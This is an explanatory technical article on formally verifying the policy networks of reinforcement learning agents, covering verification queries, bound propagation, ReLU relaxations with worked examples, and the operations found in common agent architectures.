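# Verifying reinforcement learning agents with different neural network architectures

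## What a policy network is and what a verifier decides about it

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. These networks steer robots, choose the picture quality of streamed video and set the rate at which computers send data over the internet. Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that proves properties of programs. A verifier takes a trained network and a statement about its outputs over a whole region of inputs, and either proves the statement or finds an input for which it is false. The first verifiers that researchers used on reinforcement learning agents handled networks built from two or three simple operations. Agents use many other operations, and what a verifier can prove about a network depends a good deal on which ones the network contains.

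### The agent and its network

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation (a list of numbers describing its situation) and selects an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts it to raise the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. When a neural network represents the policy, that network is called the policy network. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) sets out the full formalism.

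Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, for example, trained a small policy network to steer a wheeled robot, the Turtlebot, to a target without a map. The network takes nine numbers as input: seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and the distance to the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and its three outputs correspond to moving forward, turning left and turning right. The reward at each step was three times the reduction in distance to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage delay, with 1 added for reaching the target and 1 subtracted for a collision.

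Once training ends, the reward drops out of the picture. What remains is a fixed function, nine numbers in and three numbers out, and the robot performs the action with the largest output. That function is what a verifier examines. (Some policy networks output probabilities, and during training the agent draws its action at random from them. In networking applications, at least, common practice after deployment is simply to take the most probable action, according to Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*.)

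The usual building block of such a function is a layer. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) define a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input x into f(Ax + b). Ax + b is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. A feedforward network chains layers together so that data flows through them without loops.

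For verification, it is more useful to describe the network at a finer level, as a graph of operations. Each node is a single step, such as a matrix product or a ReLU, and each edge carries a result to the next step. The graph can branch and rejoin. For example, Pensieve, an agent that picks the bitrate for streamed video, takes 25 inputs. In the version that Zangooei and colleagues analysed, the network splits these into six groups, sends each group through its own affine layer, joins the results, and then applies a ReLU and two further affine layers with another ReLU between them. A verifier must handle the splitting and joining as well as the arithmetic.

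### The question a verifier answers

A verification query consists of the network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. P specifies which observations to consider, and Q describes a violation of the desired property. The verifier looks for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If it finds one, it answers SAT (for "satisfiable") and returns x as a counterexample. If it establishes that no such x exists, it answers UNSAT, which means the desired property holds for every input that P allows.

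*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses Pensieve as one of its three case studies. Pensieve's observation includes the network speed and download time for each of the last eight video segments, and the amount of video waiting in the buffer. Its six outputs stand for bitrates from 300 to 4300 kilobits per second, and the agent picks the bitrate with the largest output. One obvious requirement is that the agent should pick a high resolution when the connection is good and the buffer is full.

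In the queries for this requirement, P restricts the eight speed readings to the top of their range, the eight download times to small values and the buffer to nearly full, and leaves the other inputs free within their normal limits. If "high" means one of the top two bitrates, the network violates the requirement when one of the four lower outputs is at least as large as all the others. Checking this takes four queries, one for each low bitrate i, and in each query Q consists of the five inequalities yᵢ ≥ yⱼ for j ≠ i. Four UNSAT answers prove the requirement for all of the infinitely many observations in the region. A SAT answer to any query comes with 25 input values that an engineer can feed to the network to reproduce the violation.

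A property can also compare two runs of the same policy. For example, if the measured speed goes up and nothing else changes, the chosen bitrate should not go down. Zangooei and colleagues check such properties by placing two copies of the network side by side and running one query for each forbidden pair of choices. The second copy's input equals the first's plus a small bounded change. The two copies together can be treated as one larger network N, so the question keeps the same form.

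Verification can reveal flaws that testing misses, as the Turtlebot experiment illustrates. Amir and colleagues kept 780 trained policies, all with success rates of at least 96% in training, so these rates barely distinguished them. They then checked, among other things, whether a policy could ever drive the robot forward into an obstacle while another direction was free. Verification identified policies prone to collisions or to endless turning on the spot, and trials on the physical robot confirmed that these policies were flawed.

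The guarantee covers only what P and Q express. A network that always outputs the same action passes any test of stability under small input changes, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, but it would be a useless agent.

### Bounds, cases and the three families of method

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches the correct yes or no given enough time. Soundness is essential, because a "proved" from an unsound verifier gives little more assurance than a passed test. Many useful tools are incomplete and sometimes return "unknown".

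One of Bollig's example networks is small enough to show the machinery by hand. It computes the larger of two numbers as

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the property be that the output never exceeds 1. This is true because the output is the larger of the two inputs. The proof method that takes the least computation is to track the interval each value can lie in. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The second does too, and the third always outputs 0. Adding these intervals puts the output between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores the connection between the terms. When x₂ is large, the first term has to be small.

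A relaxation gives a tighter bound by replacing an awkward operation with simple upper and lower bounds that enclose it. For an input z between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(z). Replacing the first ReLU with that line gives an upper bound on the output of (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂, which equals (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 and is at most 1.5. This bound is still too loose to meet the target.

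The verifier can therefore split the question into two cases. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU is active and the output is exactly x₁. Where x₁ < x₂, it is inactive and the output is exactly x₂. Neither x₁ nor x₂ can exceed 1, so the answer is UNSAT. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose, and bounds each case again until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. It can split on the state of a ReLU, as here, or cut the input region into smaller pieces. Zangooei and colleagues found that cutting the input region worked better for their networking agents.

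Existing methods fall into three families, which differ mainly in what they compute.

Constraint solving turns the whole query into equations and inequalities and searches for numbers that satisfy all of them. Affine operations translate directly. For a ReLU with input z and output y, either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers work through these cases by logical search. Mixed-integer programming represents the choice with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes an encoding that sets z = y − s, with y and s both at least zero, and adds y ≤ M(1 − b) and s ≤ M′b for large enough constants M and M′. Setting b = 0 forces s to zero, so y = z and the ReLU is active, while setting b = 1 forces y to zero. The constants must be valid bounds on z, so even this exact method requires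 computing some bounds first.

Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. The intervals and the straight-line relaxation above are both examples. A single pass is fast and sound but often returns "unknown". Adding branch and bound can make the method complete for piecewise linear networks, whose operations each consist of finitely many affine pieces, as a ReLU does.

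Set-based reachability carries the entire input set through the network to compute the reachable set, which contains every output the given inputs can produce, or else a larger set that encloses it. For the small network above, the exact reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the crude enclosure was the interval from 0 to 2. With several outputs, the sets are represented by shapes such as boxes, zonotopes (images of boxes under affine maps) or general polyhedra. If the computed set does not overlap the violation Q, the property holds. If they overlap, the property is violated when the set is exact and undecided otherwise. Unlike the other families of methods, this one produces a set, which a model of the environment can take as the starting point for the agent's next decision.

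The families overlap. Carrying a box through a network is the same calculation as propagating intervals, and Landers and Doryab sort the field into only two groups, with intervals and zonotopes together in the second. Practical tools also combine methods from different families. Zangooei and colleagues ran fast bound propagation before passing a query to a mixed-integer solver, so that ReLUs whose state the bounds had already fixed needed no binary variable.

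### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these because a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Sälzer and Lange closed gaps in an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. The earlier proof relied on guessing a counterexample and checking it, but didn't show that, if any counterexample exists, one is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active. With those states fixed, the network is affine, so linear programming, which solves systems of linear inequalities in polynomial time, can find a counterexample with those states or show that there is none. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

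The same argument shows why verification can take a lot of computation. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, and a search that splits on them may have to check every pattern in the worst case. The Turtlebot's 32 ReLUs give about 4.3 billion patterns. The search usually checks far fewer, because bounds settle many ReLUs in advance. In the small example, three ReLUs give eight patterns, and only two needed checking. These counts don't show that every method must take exponential time, and nobody has proved that. Such claims usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog in "The Exponential Time Refutation". The NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis.

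Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists as coNP-hard for networks with two layers. Anyone can confirm a SAT answer by running the network once on the counterexample. No comparably short check is known for UNSAT answers in general, so a user who accepts one mostly trusts that the verifier is sound.

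### Accepted, bounded, solved

People say that a verifier "supports" an architecture, and the word can mean three quite different things.

A tool accepts a network if it can read the file and recognises every operation in the graph. It bounds the network if it also has a sound way to turn bounds on each operation's inputs into bounds on its outputs. It solves a query if it reaches UNSAT or SAT before the time limit. A tool that uses only intervals accepts and bounds the small maximum network, but it can't solve the query for the property that the output stays at or below 1, because the upper bound it computes is 2.

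Zangooei and colleagues gave each query 600 seconds and recorded the result as safe, unsafe or unknown. Only the first two count as solved. A tool can return "unknown" even if it accepts every operation in the network and bounds each one soundly.

Acceptance depends only on the tool and the network. Solving also depends on the property, the width of the input region, the machine and the time allowed, so the same tool can settle one question about a network and run out of time on the next. Zangooei and colleagues found that their three solvers had different strengths on different parts of the same property. The levels do not always come in order, because a search can happen to find a valid counterexample in a network that the tool bounds badly or not at all. A tool can prove UNSAT, however, only if it has sound bounds or an exact encoding for every operation that the property depends on.

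## Listing the operations in an agent's network

The first task in verifying an agent is to list every operation its network performs, and a description of its layers isn't enough. In *Beyond Isolation* (2026), a paper on simulated control tasks, the code for one building block declares a normalization layer, two linear layers and an activation function. The last line then adds the block's input to its output, an operation that a list of the declared layers would miss.

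### Exporting the policy

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a standard file format that stores a network's weights and a graph of its named operations. The export software runs the policy on a sample observation and records each operation. An engineer can then print the list of operations or open the file in Netron, a viewer for these graphs.

Stable Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, provides working code for this in *Exporting models*. The contents of the exported file depend on the algorithm that trained the agent. Many algorithms train two networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is used only in training. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), the sample code exports the action, the critic's estimate and the log-probability of the action. Most properties concern only the action, so the other two outputs should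 be removed, along with any operations that only they use. For soft actor-critic (SAC), the code exports only the actor.

The exported graph should compute the same function as the original, and the simplest check is to run both on the same observations. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026), a paper on robot design, reports a maximum difference of about 0.0000004 between a walking policy and its exported copy. Exploy, an export tool for robot policies, makes this comparison at every step of whole simulated runs. The graph's list of inputs also needs checking. RAI Institute's *Exporter Tutorial*, which documents Exploy, warns that if the code computes an input afresh instead of reading a stored value, the exporter drops that input from the graph and only prints a message.

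### Where the verified part begins and ends

An agent's network is one stage between its sensors and its motors, and export tools differ in which other stages they include. Exploy puts every stage from computing the observation to producing the final commands into one file. NVIDIA's `protomotions.utils.export_utils` module has one function that exports only the model and another that includes action processing. Stable Baselines3 includes the step that scales image pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 but leaves out the clipping or rescaling of actions. Two files exported from the same agent can therefore contain different functions, and a proof about one may not hold for the other.

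The main issue at the input is normalization, which usually subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation. These statistics keep changing during training. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) freezes them after 100 million samples and saves them with the policy. Once frozen, they are constants, so the normalization is affine. The *LACE-CRAFT* policy also clips each normalized input to between −5 and 5, which adds a piecewise linear step.

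If the file leaves out the normalization, the input condition P has to use normalized units. For example, if a joint angle has a mean of 0.2 radians and a standard deviation of 0.05, angles from 0.1 to 0.3 radians correspond to inputs from −2 to 2. Someone who enters 0.1 and 0.3 directly will instead get a result for angles from 0.205 to 0.215 radians.

Many agents also receive several recent observations at once, because a single one doesn't show how things are moving. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) compares different numbers of observations for a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree H1. The agent's average return was 99.1 with a stack of eight observations and 77.9 with a single one, and a stack of sixteen did worse than eight. For one decision, stacking makes the input longer but adds no new kind of operation. It also makes P harder to write, since the stacked observations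 should describe a history that could happen.

The same difficulty arises within a single observation. The *LACE-CRAFT* policy takes 58 numbers as input. Eleven are placeholders that never change, so P should fix them. Eight more are sine-wave signals that mark the rhythm of the robot's steps. If P lets each of these range freely from −1 to 1, it includes combinations that the signals never produce together. An UNSAT answer would still be valid, but a counterexample might be impossible in practice.

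A policy that chooses among a few actions often ends with a softmax, which turns each score zᵢ into the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The largest score always gets the largest probability, so if the agent takes the most probable action, verification can leave out the softmax and the output condition Q can compare the scores directly.

For continuous actions such as motor commands, Stable Baselines3's *Policy Networks* lists two ways to keep the output within limits. PPO clips it, and SAC passes it through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Because tanh is increasing, a limit on the action translates into a limit on the input to tanh. For example, an action is at most 0.5 exactly when the input is at most about 0.549. Tanh can therefore often stay outside the verified part as well.

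Whoever lists the operations also has to decide whether to include random sampling. The actor in *Agentic Robot Creation* draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution during training and uses the mean afterwards. A setting in Stable Baselines3's export code controls whether the graph includes the sampling. If the deployed agent still samples, a proof about the mean doesn't cover the actions it takes, since a Gaussian can produce values far from its mean. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) limited their verification tool, whiRL, to deterministic policies for now. They noted that many agents for computer systems use randomness, partly because it can keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck.

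### Four groups of operations

Once the boundary is fixed, each operation inside it belongs to one of four groups. How hard the network is to verify depends largely on which groups its operations fall into.

Affine operations include matrix products with fixed weights, convolutions, average pooling, normalization with fixed statistics, and sums of two earlier results. A verifier can represent them exactly.

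Piecewise linear operations include ReLU, max pooling and clipping. A verifier can also handle these exactly if there is enough time to go through the cases.

Smooth functions of one variable include tanh, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), SiLU, and ELU. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies x by its sigmoid. ELU, the exponential linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative x with eˣ − 1. No finite set of straight pieces matches these curves exactly, so a verifier usually needs a relaxation.

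The last group consists of operations that combine several varying quantities, such as products, division, softmax and layer normalization. Bounds on these operations have to account for how the quantities vary together.

An operation's name in the ONNX file doesn't always show which group it belongs to. "Mul" may multiply a value by a constant, which is affine, or by another value that depends on the observation, which isn't. "MatMul", the matrix product, has the same ambiguity. For each of these nodes, one has to trace the inputs back to see which of them depend on the observation.

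A file can make an operation such as SiLU look harder than it is. According to ONNX's *Swish* page, the format added a single operator for SiLU in version 24 of its operator set. Stable Baselines3's examples use versions 17 and 18, in which SiLU has to be written as a sigmoid followed by a product of two varying quantities, x and sigmoid(x). For x between −1 and 1, the sigmoid lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A tool that treats the two factors as unrelated will bound the product between −0.73 and 0.73, but the true range is −0.27 to 0.73.

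### Two policies side by side

The default PPO network in Stable Baselines3 has two hidden layers of 64 units, and the library's export examples include a network of this kind with tanh activations. For swinging up a pendulum, with three numbers as input and one as output, such a network has about 4,500 parameters (weights and biases). *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) also uses two tanh layers of 64 units in a policy for a harder task, steering instruments through blood vessels.

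The second policy uses SimBa, an architecture that Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed so that performance would keep improving as the network grows. It normalizes the observation, then applies a linear layer and a residual block. The block applies a layer normalization, a linear layer that widens the data fourfold, a ReLU and a linear layer that narrows it again, then adds the block's input to the result. A second layer normalization and a final linear layer follow. The default actor has one block of width 128 and would have about 133,000 parameters for the pendulum.

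| Group | Small tanh policy | SimBa policy trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 3 linear layers | Input normalization, 4 linear layers, 1 addition |
| Piecewise linear | None | 512 ReLUs |
| Smooth, one variable | 128 tanh units | 1 tanh on the action |
| Several varying quantities | None | 2 layer normalizations of 128 values each |

Layer normalization rescales a list of numbers so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. The list (1, 2, 3) becomes about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the last number rises to 6, the result is about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), so the first two outputs change even though their inputs did not.

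ONNX's *LayerNormalization* page breaks the operation into ten steps. Six are affine: taking the mean, subtracting it, averaging the squared differences, adding a small constant to prevent division by zero, and scaling and shifting by learned constants. The square, the square root and the reciprocal are functions of one variable. The remaining step multiplies two quantities that both vary, each difference and the reciprocal of the standard deviation. The SimBa policy has 256 of these products, 128 for each normalization.

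An exported ONNX file may show layer normalization as ten steps or as a single node, because the LayerNormalization operator arrived in version 17 and Stable Baselines3's export code works from version 14. A verifier might recognise one form and reject the other. Networks with the same architecture name can also contain different operations. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots, uses a version of SimBa that multiplies each block's contribution by 1/√N, where N is the number of blocks. That factor is a constant, so it adds only an affine step.

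### What agents are built from

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues listed the sizes of 13 agents for computer systems. DeepRM, which allocates computing resources, was the smallest, with 20 neurons. Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data, and Decima, which schedules computing jobs, had 48 each. Pensieve had 384, the traffic optimizer AuTO had 1,200, and NEO, which plans database queries, had about 1,500. The researchers attributed the small sizes to inputs that experts had chosen by hand, which left less for the network to compute.

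Many robot policies are still in that range. *HALO* (2026) uses four layers of 32 units for a simple hopping robot, 128 neurons in all. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, it uses layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, or 896 neurons. That network turns 80 inputs into target positions for 23 joints, 50 times a second. *LACE-CRAFT* and *Agentic Robot Creation* use the same three layer sizes, as does *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which describes a policy exported to ONNX and run on a real four-legged robot. These policies differ in their activation functions from the networks whiRL could verify, which had to be piecewise linear. The hopper's policy uses Swish and the others use ELU.

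Agents that take images as input are much larger. The Atari setup in *PolicyGuard* (2026) takes four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, and applies three convolutional layers with ReLUs. If the layers don't pad the edges of their inputs, they contain 21,120 ReLUs. These operations are all affine or piecewise linear, but the recurrent unit that follows them is neither.

Parameter count can be a poor guide to how much a convolutional network computes, because a convolution reuses a few weights across the whole image. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) describes a residual convolutional agent for 96-by-96 colour images with 4.4 million parameters. One convolution in its first stage has only 20,784 parameters but outputs 110,592 numbers. *Impoola* (2025) cuts a similar network from 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million by averaging each feature map before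 the last linear layer. Averaging is affine, so it adds no operation that is difficult to verify, but the convolutions and their activations remain.

Residual networks with normalization have grown quickly, though often in the critic, which a verifier can ignore. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) added layer normalization after each dense layer and enlarged the critic to about 5 million parameters. They found that enlarging the actor helped much less and sometimes hurt. Lee and colleagues found the same with SimBa, whose default critic has two blocks of width 512 and whose default actor has one block of width 128.

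Some actors are large. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach goals in simulation and deepened both the actor and the critic. Most agents that work from state readings have two to five layers. In the paper's deepest runs, the critic's networks had 1,024 layers and the actor had 512, because training became unstable with a deeper actor. Each dense layer has a layer normalization and a Swish activation. At the width of 256 units used to compare depths, a 512-layer actor would contain 512 layer normalizations and 131,072 Swish units. In one maze task, a deeper actor helped more than a deeper critic, so designers have a reason to build such networks.

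Recurrent agents carry a memory from one decision to the next. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) calls them stateful. A common building block is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which mixes its old memory h with a candidate c to form (1 − u)h + uc. The mixing weight u comes from a sigmoid and c from a tanh. Because h, u and c all vary, the GRU contains products from the hardest group. When Exploy exports a recurrent policy, the memory becomes an extra input and an extra output, so P must specify which memories are possible.

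DreamerV3 has a recurrent world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond. As *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) explains, an encoder turns the observation into a compact code, a recurrent network maintains a memory, and the actor receives only the code and the memory. To check how the agent responds to an observation, a verifier must therefore include the encoder and the recurrent network, but can leave out the parts that predict rewards and reconstruct images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists the components, which include a GRU, SiLU activations, a logarithmic rescaling of the inputs and RMSNorm, a relative of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. One configuration has 18.2 million parameters, according to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), and the image decoder accounts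 for many of them.

DreamerV3 also draws its compact code at random from softmax distributions, so using the mean action doesn't make the agent deterministic. One option is to treat the random draw as another input and prove the property for every possible draw. Another is to run the agent with the most probable code each time and verify that version.

Transformers replace the single memory with attention, which lets the network use information from many earlier steps. Attention multiplies varying quantities together to score each step, applies a softmax to the scores, and multiplies the results by other varying quantities. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses policies with the GPT-2 language model's architecture, most with six or eight layers of width 256. *LocoFormer* (2025) applies a transformer to walking robots. Its six layers and 128-step segments allow its memory to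 reach back 896 steps, or about 18 seconds, so P may have to describe a long history.

Graph networks suit agents whose inputs are connected objects, such as a team of robots that exchange messages. *CoDreamer* (2024) adds graph layers to a Dreamer-style agent. Its world model has 16 to 22 million parameters and its actor has 1.6 million. If the connections are fixed and a layer only sums messages, the operation is affine. If the layer also computes each message's weight from the data, it multiplies weights by messages, and both vary with the input.

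A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and applies a network repeatedly to turn them into an action. The function to verify therefore contains one copy of the network for each repetition and takes the random numbers as an extra input.

Some agents are language models trained further with reinforcement learning. *MemPO* (2026) describes one that answers questions by searching the web. At each step it reads the questions, its own running summary and the latest search results, then writes a new summary and either a search query or an answer. This text is its action, and the model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token feeding into the next. The model uses the same operations as other transformers, but requirements such as "the summary leaves out nothing essential" have no obvious translation into inequalities between numbers. Q can, however, describe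 the actions of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

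## Why linear and convolutional layers are the easy part, and where that coverage stops

Affine operations are the easiest for a verifier to handle, followed by ReLU, which consists of just two affine pieces. The first tools that researchers applied to reinforcement learning agents supported little else. Simple geometry explains why the tools started with these operations and why they were hard to extend to others.

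### Affine layers don't bend a set

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, so the possible inputs form a square. If a layer computes p = a + b and q = a − b, the square becomes a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Its edges are still straight, as they would be after any affine layer, so a verifier that can describe the set before the layer can also describe it exactly afterwards.

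A constraint solver describes the square with the inequalities −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ b ≤ 1. It represents the layer by adding the equations p = a + b and q = a − b. These equations don't split the problem into cases, so the layer adds no branches to the search.

Set-based tools often describe a set using generators, which are vectors that span it. Every point of the square is a·(1, 0) + b·(0, 1). Applying the layer to the two vectors gives every point of the diamond as a·(1, 1) + b·(1, −1), with the same limits on a and b. A star set generalises this idea to all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. An affine layer Wx + d changes the centre c to Wc + d and each generator v to Wv, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) uses sets of this kind.

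Bound propagation also benefits from linearity. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes a version that rewrites the bounds layer by layer, from the output backwards, until they depend only on the network's inputs. At an affine layer, this is ordinary substitution, which loses no precision.

Plain intervals are the exception. They only bound p and q separately between −2 and 2, which gives a box with twice the area of the diamond. The box contains the point (2, 2), although p and q can never both equal 2. This loss of precision comes from the intervals, so a verifier can avoid it by using one of the other descriptions.

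Solvers also calculate with finite precision, so "exactly" means up to a small numerical error. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska used CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, with a precision of 10⁻⁸ and considered errors of that size negligible.

### A convolution is a matrix with many zeros

A convolution slides a small filter along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. With the filter [1, −1] and inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. A matrix with the rows [1, −1, 0] and [0, 1, −1] gives the same result, so the convolution is an affine layer whose matrix repeats a few weights and has zeros everywhere else. Average pooling is also affine. Averaging neighbouring pairs of the same inputs gives a matrix with the rows [½, ½, 0] and [0, ½, ½].

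Everything that holds for affine layers also holds for convolutions. Dethise and colleagues encoded the convolutions in Pensieve, a video-streaming agent, by limiting each weighted sum to the inputs its filter covers.

These matrices can be very large. The usual first layer for Atari games applies 32 filters to 28,224 inputs. Each filter covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames and moves four pixels at a time, which produces 12,800 outputs. The full matrix would have about 361 million entries, more than 99% of them zero. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) avoids building such a matrix by representing the centre and generators of a star set as images, so a tool can apply the filters to each image directly.

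In the Atari network, a ReLU follows each of the 12,800 outputs. Most of the difficulty of verifying the network lies there.

### ReLU: split it or relax it

Let z be the input to a ReLU, y its output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on z. If l is at least 0, then y = z. If u is at most 0, then y = 0. In both cases the verifier can treat the ReLU as an affine operation. It needs to do more work only when l is negative and u is positive.

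The exact method cuts the set in two along z = 0. It leaves the part with z ≥ 0 unchanged and replaces z with zero in the other part. Each part still has straight edges, so the next affine layer is again easy to handle. But with N such ReLUs in a layer, the exact method can produce up to 2ᴺ sets, as the ImageStars paper proves for its own sets.

The alternative is to keep a single, slightly larger set. The triangle relaxation replaces y = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

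y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU on a graph of y against z. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the whole line between l and u. Rüdiger Ehlers introduced this relaxation in 2017 in the Planet verifier. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) finds it tighter than the relaxation in Reluplex, another early verifier. In a star set, each relaxed ReLU adds one variable and three inequalities. The same construction works for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

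*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU reduces to the triangle if its 0-or-1 variable may take any value from 0 to 1. A mixed-integer solver that starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement therefore starts from the same relaxation as Planet.

Once the verifier has relaxed every uncertain ReLU, the whole query is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) explains that this relaxation makes the method incomplete. If the linear program has no solution, the property holds, but a solution doesn't prove that the property fails, because it may lie in the part of a triangle that the real ReLU never reaches.

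The triangle is looser when the bounds on z are wider. The gap is largest at z = 0, where the upper line is −ul/(u − l) above the true value. This maximum gap is 1 for z between −2 and 2, but only 0.05 for z between −0.1 and 0.1. This is a large part of why questions about a small neighbourhood of one observation are much easier to answer than questions about everything an agent might observe.

### A worked example

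The layer that turned the square into a diamond can serve as the first layer of a small network. Adding a ReLU to each output and summing the results gives

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier looks for an input with y > 2.5.

Interval analysis bounds both a + b and a − b between −2 and 2. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4, but this bound doesn't prove the property.

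**Triangle relaxation.** With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b terms cancel because this calculation tracks how both ReLUs depend on the same inputs. The bound is better but still above 2.5. The linear program can reach 3 at a = 1 and b = 0, where it sets both ReLU outputs to 1.5. The real network outputs 1 + 1 = 2 on that input, so this isn't a counterexample, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

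**Splitting.** Suppose it splits on the sign of a + b.

- If a + b ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. The other outputs at most 2, so y ≤ 2 and this case needs no further splitting.
- If a + b ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs a + b. Relaxing the other gives y ≤ a + b + (a − b)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of a − b.
  - If a − b ≥ 0, then y = (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, which is at most 2.
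  - If a − b ≤ 0, then y = a + b, which is also at most 2.

The three remaining cases all give y ≤ 2, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. The bound of 2 is also the true maximum, since the network outputs 2 whenever a = 1. Two ReLUs have four patterns of active and inactive states, but the verifier needed only three cases because one bound covered two patterns.

The relaxation gave 3 instead of 2 because it treated the two ReLUs separately. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that relaxing each neuron alone discards the dependencies between neurons in a layer, and mentions a method called k-ReLU that takes them into account. In this example, the tightest straight-line bound on the sum of both ReLUs is y ≤ a + 1, which gives 2 without any splitting. For larger groups of neurons, finding such joint bounds takes much more computation.

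In a piecewise linear network like the one in the example, a linear program settles every case exactly after enough splits. Splitting a tanh doesn't allow this, because each piece is still curved. Relaxation still works for such functions, since straight lines can enclose a curve, and the preimage paper notes that linear bounds exist for activations that aren't piecewise linear. A verifier can therefore still be sound on a tanh network, but the simple argument that splitting must eventually give an exact answer no longer applies.

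### Verily and whiRL

The early verifiers were built around this kind of reasoning. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Planet handled fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers with ReLU activations. Reluplex handled fully connected ReLU networks, and its developers tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The first work on verifying reinforcement learning agents used Marabou, which extends Reluplex.

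That work was Verily, which Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* as, to their knowledge, the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Its successor, whiRL, was published in 2021 by a team that included three of Verily's four developers. Both tools pass their queries to Marabou, so they required a feedforward, piecewise linear network and linear or piecewise linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. The policy in whiRL also had to be deterministic.

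#### DeepRM

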